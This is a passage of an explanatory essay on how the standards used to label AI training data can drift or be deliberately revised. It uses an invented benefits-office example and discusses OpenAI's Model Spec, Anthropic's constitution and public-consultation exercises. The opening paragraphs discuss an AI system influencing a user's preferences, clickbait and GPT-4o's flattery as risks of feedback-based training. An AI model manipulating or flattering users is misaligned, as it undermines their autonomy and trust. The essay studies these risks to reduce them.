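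A developer can instead make the system consider only the immediate result. This rules out some plans that take several steps to work, but clickbait works in one. Considering later results would discourage clickbait, because readers eventually lose trust, but it would also give the system time to benefit from converting Bob. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people come to regret but won't help with influence that leaves them permanently satisfied.

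Carroll and colleagues also consider acting only when the action is better than doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case this again leaves only inaction, because the sceptic and the believer disagree. The remaining option is to decide that one set of preferences is the right one, but somebody has to make that decision because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. For example, the −100 could be a pupil's dislike of a first violin lesson.

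### Checking whether the raters have changed

The office can't avoid that choice, but it can measure whether its assistant is changing how claimants judge. It could randomly assign new claimants to the old or the new version, and after three months ask everyone in both groups, including those who had stopped using the assistant, to judge the same stored letter. Suppose 70% of 300 claimants in the old group find the letter acceptable, compared with 80% of 300 in the new group, a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about 7. Because the groups were assigned at random and judged the same letter, the new version has probably changed how claimants judge.

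The office would then need to know why. It could ask both groups a factual question, such as how long a claimant must wait before appealing. If the new group answers correctly more often, its members may be accepting the letter because they understand the rules better. If more of them wrongly believe the wait is thirty days, the office shouldn't use their approval to train the assistant.

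## When should the standard change, and who decides?

The benefits office can measure a change in its reviewers' or claimants' standard and still not know whether to adopt the new one. If it freezes the standard at month 1, it keeps that month's mistakes, such as approving letters with the false thirty-day wait. But if it follows whatever reviewers currently do, their habits become policy, including accepting "your evidence was insufficient" as a reason for refusing a claim. Experiments can't settle which is worse, so the rest of this section relies mostly on argument and on what developers have published about their own rules.

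### Reasons to change a standard and reasons to keep it

Shankar and colleagues found that people discover some of their criteria only by grading outputs, so a standard written before anyone has read a letter will probably be incomplete.

Moral views can also improve. Until 1986, Britain's allowance for carers of severely disabled people excluded married women living with their husbands. A reviewer in 1980 who checked a decision to refuse one of these women against the rules would have labelled it acceptable, and an assistant trained on her labels, never updated, would still be refusing them.

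Sometimes a verdict changes although the principle behind it does not. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, mention a hospital in New Orleans whose staff, unable to evacuate everyone after a storm, stopped putting the most vulnerable patients first and began to favour those who would benefit most. The researchers then asked people to allocate scarce cures in an imaginary epidemic. Each participant answered 20 questions, choosing between two plans after seeing how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk. One formula in their model for how much a person approves of an allocation is

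R = sum over groups of w × min(x, c)

Here x is the share of a group that has received the cure, w is the priority the person gives that group, and c is the share she considers enough. Suppose she gives older people a priority of 3 until 60% of them have the cure, and health workers a priority of 2 until 80% have it. For equal gains in coverage, she will choose older people until they reach 60% and health workers after that, even though her values of w and c haven't changed.

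In the 33 usable sets of answers, people's preferences seemed to depend on earlier allocations and expected effects, but the sample was too small to establish this statistically. Reviewers at the benefits office might likewise become stricter about refusals after a new law leaves many claimants without income. The office can check whether the reviewers' principles have changed by reminding them of the old circumstances when they relabel an old letter.

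Keeping the standard fixed has advantages too. Scores stay comparable without relabelling, and the office judges claimants in the same position by the same rule. A fixed standard also makes it harder for the office to excuse bad letters. If reviewers reject 20% of June's letters and the standard is easy to change, the office can loosen it to accept those letters instead of improving them.

OpenAI faces a similar choice with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, the company changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the rule was bad, but the company needs a better reason than the model's failure to follow it.

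### Telling a correction from drift

Four questions help to distinguish a correction from drift. None of them is decisive alone.

**Did anyone decide on the change?** If nobody with the authority to change the rules did so, the new standard probably came from habit, tiredness or new staff. It could still be a better standard, since lawyers can adopt a bad rule and reviewers can notice a real fault months before anyone meets to discuss it.

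The office should ask whether anyone can state a reason for the change. "We've become stricter" only describes the change, while "a telephone call would let claimants send the missing document" is a reason that other people can check. The office should check that reason, because people can justify even choices they never made, as Wu's participants did.

**Does the change apply to old cases when reviewers relabel them?** Relabelling old cases shows how far the standard has moved, and it can show whether the new labels fit the stated reason for the change. If they fit, reviewers will now reject old letters that have the fault and still accept those that don't. If reviewers reject more letters of every kind, the reason doesn't explain the new labels. A new law is an exception, since it may apply only from a certain date.

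**Would earlier reviewers accept the change on reflection?** The office can show former reviewers their old labels, the new reason, the evidence for it and the best argument against it, and give them time to think. People who left before the change are better to ask than those who stayed, because the standards of those who stayed may have shifted with everyone else's.

This last test is based on reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together. A former reviewer might accept the principle that an office shouldn't refuse a claim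 over something the claimant could easily supply, and so give up her old verdict on the missing payslip. Or she might keep the verdict and decide the principle is too broad.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that this process may only rearrange people's prejudices, because consistent beliefs can still be wrong. A panel in 1980 might have reflected carefully and agreed that married women didn't need the carers' allowance. Defenders of the method answer that people must also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts, a version called wide reflective equilibrium. This answer works only if someone presents the rival view, so the office should include claimants in the discussion. Even then, careful people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

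The office also has to ask the former reviewers instead of predicting their answer. OpenAI similarly tells its model, in its October 2026 Model Spec, to help users reflect but not to treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

### The tests applied to the telephone rule

Suppose reviewers rejected one in ten refusals sent without a telephone call in month 1, but reject seven in ten of the same letters in month 9. The written instructions haven't changed. The office investigates, with these invented results:

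| Question | What the office finds |
|---|---|
| Did anyone decide on the change? | No. Two reviewers began rejecting these letters after a talk by a claimants' adviser, and their colleagues followed. |
| Can anyone state a reason? | Yes. A call would let claimants supply missing documents. In 31 of 50 old refusals over a missing document, the claimant produced it on appeal. |
| Does the change apply to old cases? | Partly. Reviewers now reject 75 of 100 old refusals over missing documents. They also reject 65 of 100 refusals for income above the limit, where a call would have made no difference. |
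| Would earlier reviewers accept it? | Three who left before the talk accept it for missing documents. None accepts it for income. |

The office should adopt the rule for missing documents and tell reviewers to stop applying it to income. Nobody authorised the change, but the office can fix that by making a proper decision now. It then has to relabel the old refusals over missing documents or leave them out of training. It should also consider reopening the claims, because relabelling the woman's letter won't restore her housing supplement.

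### What a change log should contain

In a year's time, someone may ask why the office began to reject these letters. Barker (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, summarises a proposal for recording how a team collects feedback on a machine-learning system and what it does with it. Documents such as model cards describe a system at one moment, whereas a FeedbackLog records a sequence of changes. It opens with a starting point, adds a four-part record for each consultation, and closes with a final summary that answers the same questions as the starting point. The office's log might look like this:

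| Part of the log | Entry for the telephone rule |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Instructions version 3, assistant version 8, ten reviewers. Reviewers flag 17% of the month-1 reference set. |
| Elicitation: who gives feedback, and why? | Three former reviewers and five claimants, because rejections of refusals without a call have risen sharply. |
| Feedback: what do they tell the office? | All three reviewers and four claimants want a call when a document is missing. One claimant finds calls distressing and prefers letters. |
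| Incorporation: what does the office consider changing, where, when and why? | From 1 October, staff must offer a call before the assistant refuses over a missing document. The office rejects a wider rule covering income. The head of appeals approves both decisions. |
| Summary: what is the overall effect? | Reviewers relabel the reference set under the new rule and flag 16% of it. |
| Final summary | Instructions version 4, assistant version 9, the same reference set and measures. |

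Barker's team designed the format for machine-learning projects in general, so labels need some extra fields. For each label, the office should store the date, a code for the reviewer, the version of the instructions, the exact question, the material the reviewer saw and any AI suggestion. If an AI grader produced the label, the office should also store the model version, prompt and settings. A reviewer who changes her mind should add a new label without overwriting the old one, or the office will lose the evidence of the change. Each new rule needs one example that it covers and one that it doesn't.

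The team interviewed practitioners and collected three real examples of FeedbackLogs from different industries. The practitioners expected the logs to help with audits and with tracing problems to their source, but they worried about workload and about storing sensitive feedback. The interviews show that people find the idea useful, but they don't show that the logs lead to better decisions.

### Written specifications and constitutions

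The largest public records of a changing standard come from AI companies. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, partly as guidance for researchers and labellers who create RLHF data. It keeps an archive of released versions on GitHub, starting with the second, from February 2025, and anyone can reuse the text. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it doesn't announce every revision in a blog post, so readers have to check for new versions.

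Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI lists what usually prompts a revision: public complaints, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. The document generally describes behaviour the company expects to reach within three months. It includes short examples of answers that follow a rule and answers that break it, chosen to show where the boundary lies. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution, which can't cover every case in advance and has to be interpreted through rulings. OpenAI also wants to be able to revise the rules without making them "an unstable moving target".

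The Model Spec dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule through a message to the model, and only OpenAI can set or change "system" rules. Instructions from developers rank next, then those from users, and finally "guidelines", which context alone can override. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

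OpenAI revised the document at least twice in 2026. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August update whose changes included clarifying how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. A reviewer who labels answers for sycophancy would need to know about that change. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also added guidance on personal context and human oversight, and removed most detailed style instructions because the right style depends on the user.

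Readers can dispute such descriptions because the old text is still archived. thezvi compared the two versions and found that a change described as retiring style guidance had removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious". He argues that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. He also noticed that the rule about controlling side effects had moved from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. According to an AI model he consulted, this move made no practical difference.

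Anthropic's constitution began as a list of principles for an AI judge. Kirk and colleagues summarise the original method, in which people define the constitution and a model applies it through AI feedback during training. The model compares two answers against a principle, and its choice serves as the label. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains why it wants Claude to have particular values, and said it expected to revise the document. Claude models use this constitution to write training examples and rank possible answers. A revision can therefore change AI-generated labels as soon as the developer gives the grader the new text, whereas human reviewers might take weeks to absorb it.

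There is some evidence that written reasons affect what a model learns. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li's team in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed its cheese preferences to pro-American values, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then trained both copies on the same statements about which cheeses the model liked. Afterwards, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

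When the same labels fit several values, an explanation can influence which one a model learns. In the team's tests, specifications that explained their rules also generalised better than bare lists of rules. But the team hasn't tested the method under reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold under the kind of retraining that the benefits office uses.

Revising the rules also makes compliance harder to measure. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and reports that newer ones comply better. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after their release.

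### Asking the public

Two exercises have invited the public to influence these documents. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes a process of choosing a population, collecting its principles, and then training and testing a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 US adults. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

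The researchers turned statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles on a test covering nine social categories, and it performed about equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this research to Claude's constitution, but did not replace that constitution with the public one. The researchers also influenced the result by writing the opening statements, removing irrelevant ones and deciding how to merge the rest.

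For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than propose principles. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

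The AI ranking agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political, sexual and graphic content, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which might partly explain the agreement, so the 80% is not a clean measure of support for the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and tested whether they brought the AI ranking closer to participants' choices. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

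OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change rules at higher levels of authority. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant, so it never applied the fourth test, acceptance on reflection, to the people whose views it claimed to use.

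### Who has the final say

In both exercises, the company kept control of the result. Developers choose the reviewers, write the instructions and decide how to combine the labels, and any of these can change which answer wins. In the research Kirk and colleagues surveyed, almost all the papers that trained large language models on human feedback relied on crowdworkers. In at least 13, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as defining a constitution or running the evaluation. Kirk and colleagues point out that even researchers who label nothing can influence the labels by writing the guidelines, and they call for outside scrutiny.

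OpenAI replies that a public document lets outsiders see which behaviour is intended and object to it, and that users can override many of the defaults. It also says that its participants judged each answer in isolation, without having to consider what would happen if millions of people received it. An answer that seems harmless in one conversation might help someone run a mass political persuasion campaign. OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

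The point about scale is strong, since somebody has to weigh effects that no individual rater can see, but it doesn't show that the developer should do so. Publishing the rules makes them less secret, but the complaint here is about who controls them, and users can override only the rules that OpenAI allows them to.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes letting a randomly selected council of 100 US citizens decide. After three months of training, they would pick three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts. Nobody has tried this, and whoever prepared the council's training could influence its choice. Companies could also decline the contracts and keep their own rules.

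The benefits office could start on a smaller scale. It could keep the right to propose changes to its labelling standard but require approval from a panel of claimants, front-line staff and people who hear appeals. The panel would need to see the change log and the relabelled letters, including cases that count against the office's proposal. The office should publish how it recruits the panel, because otherwise it could get the standard it wants by choosing members who agree with it.
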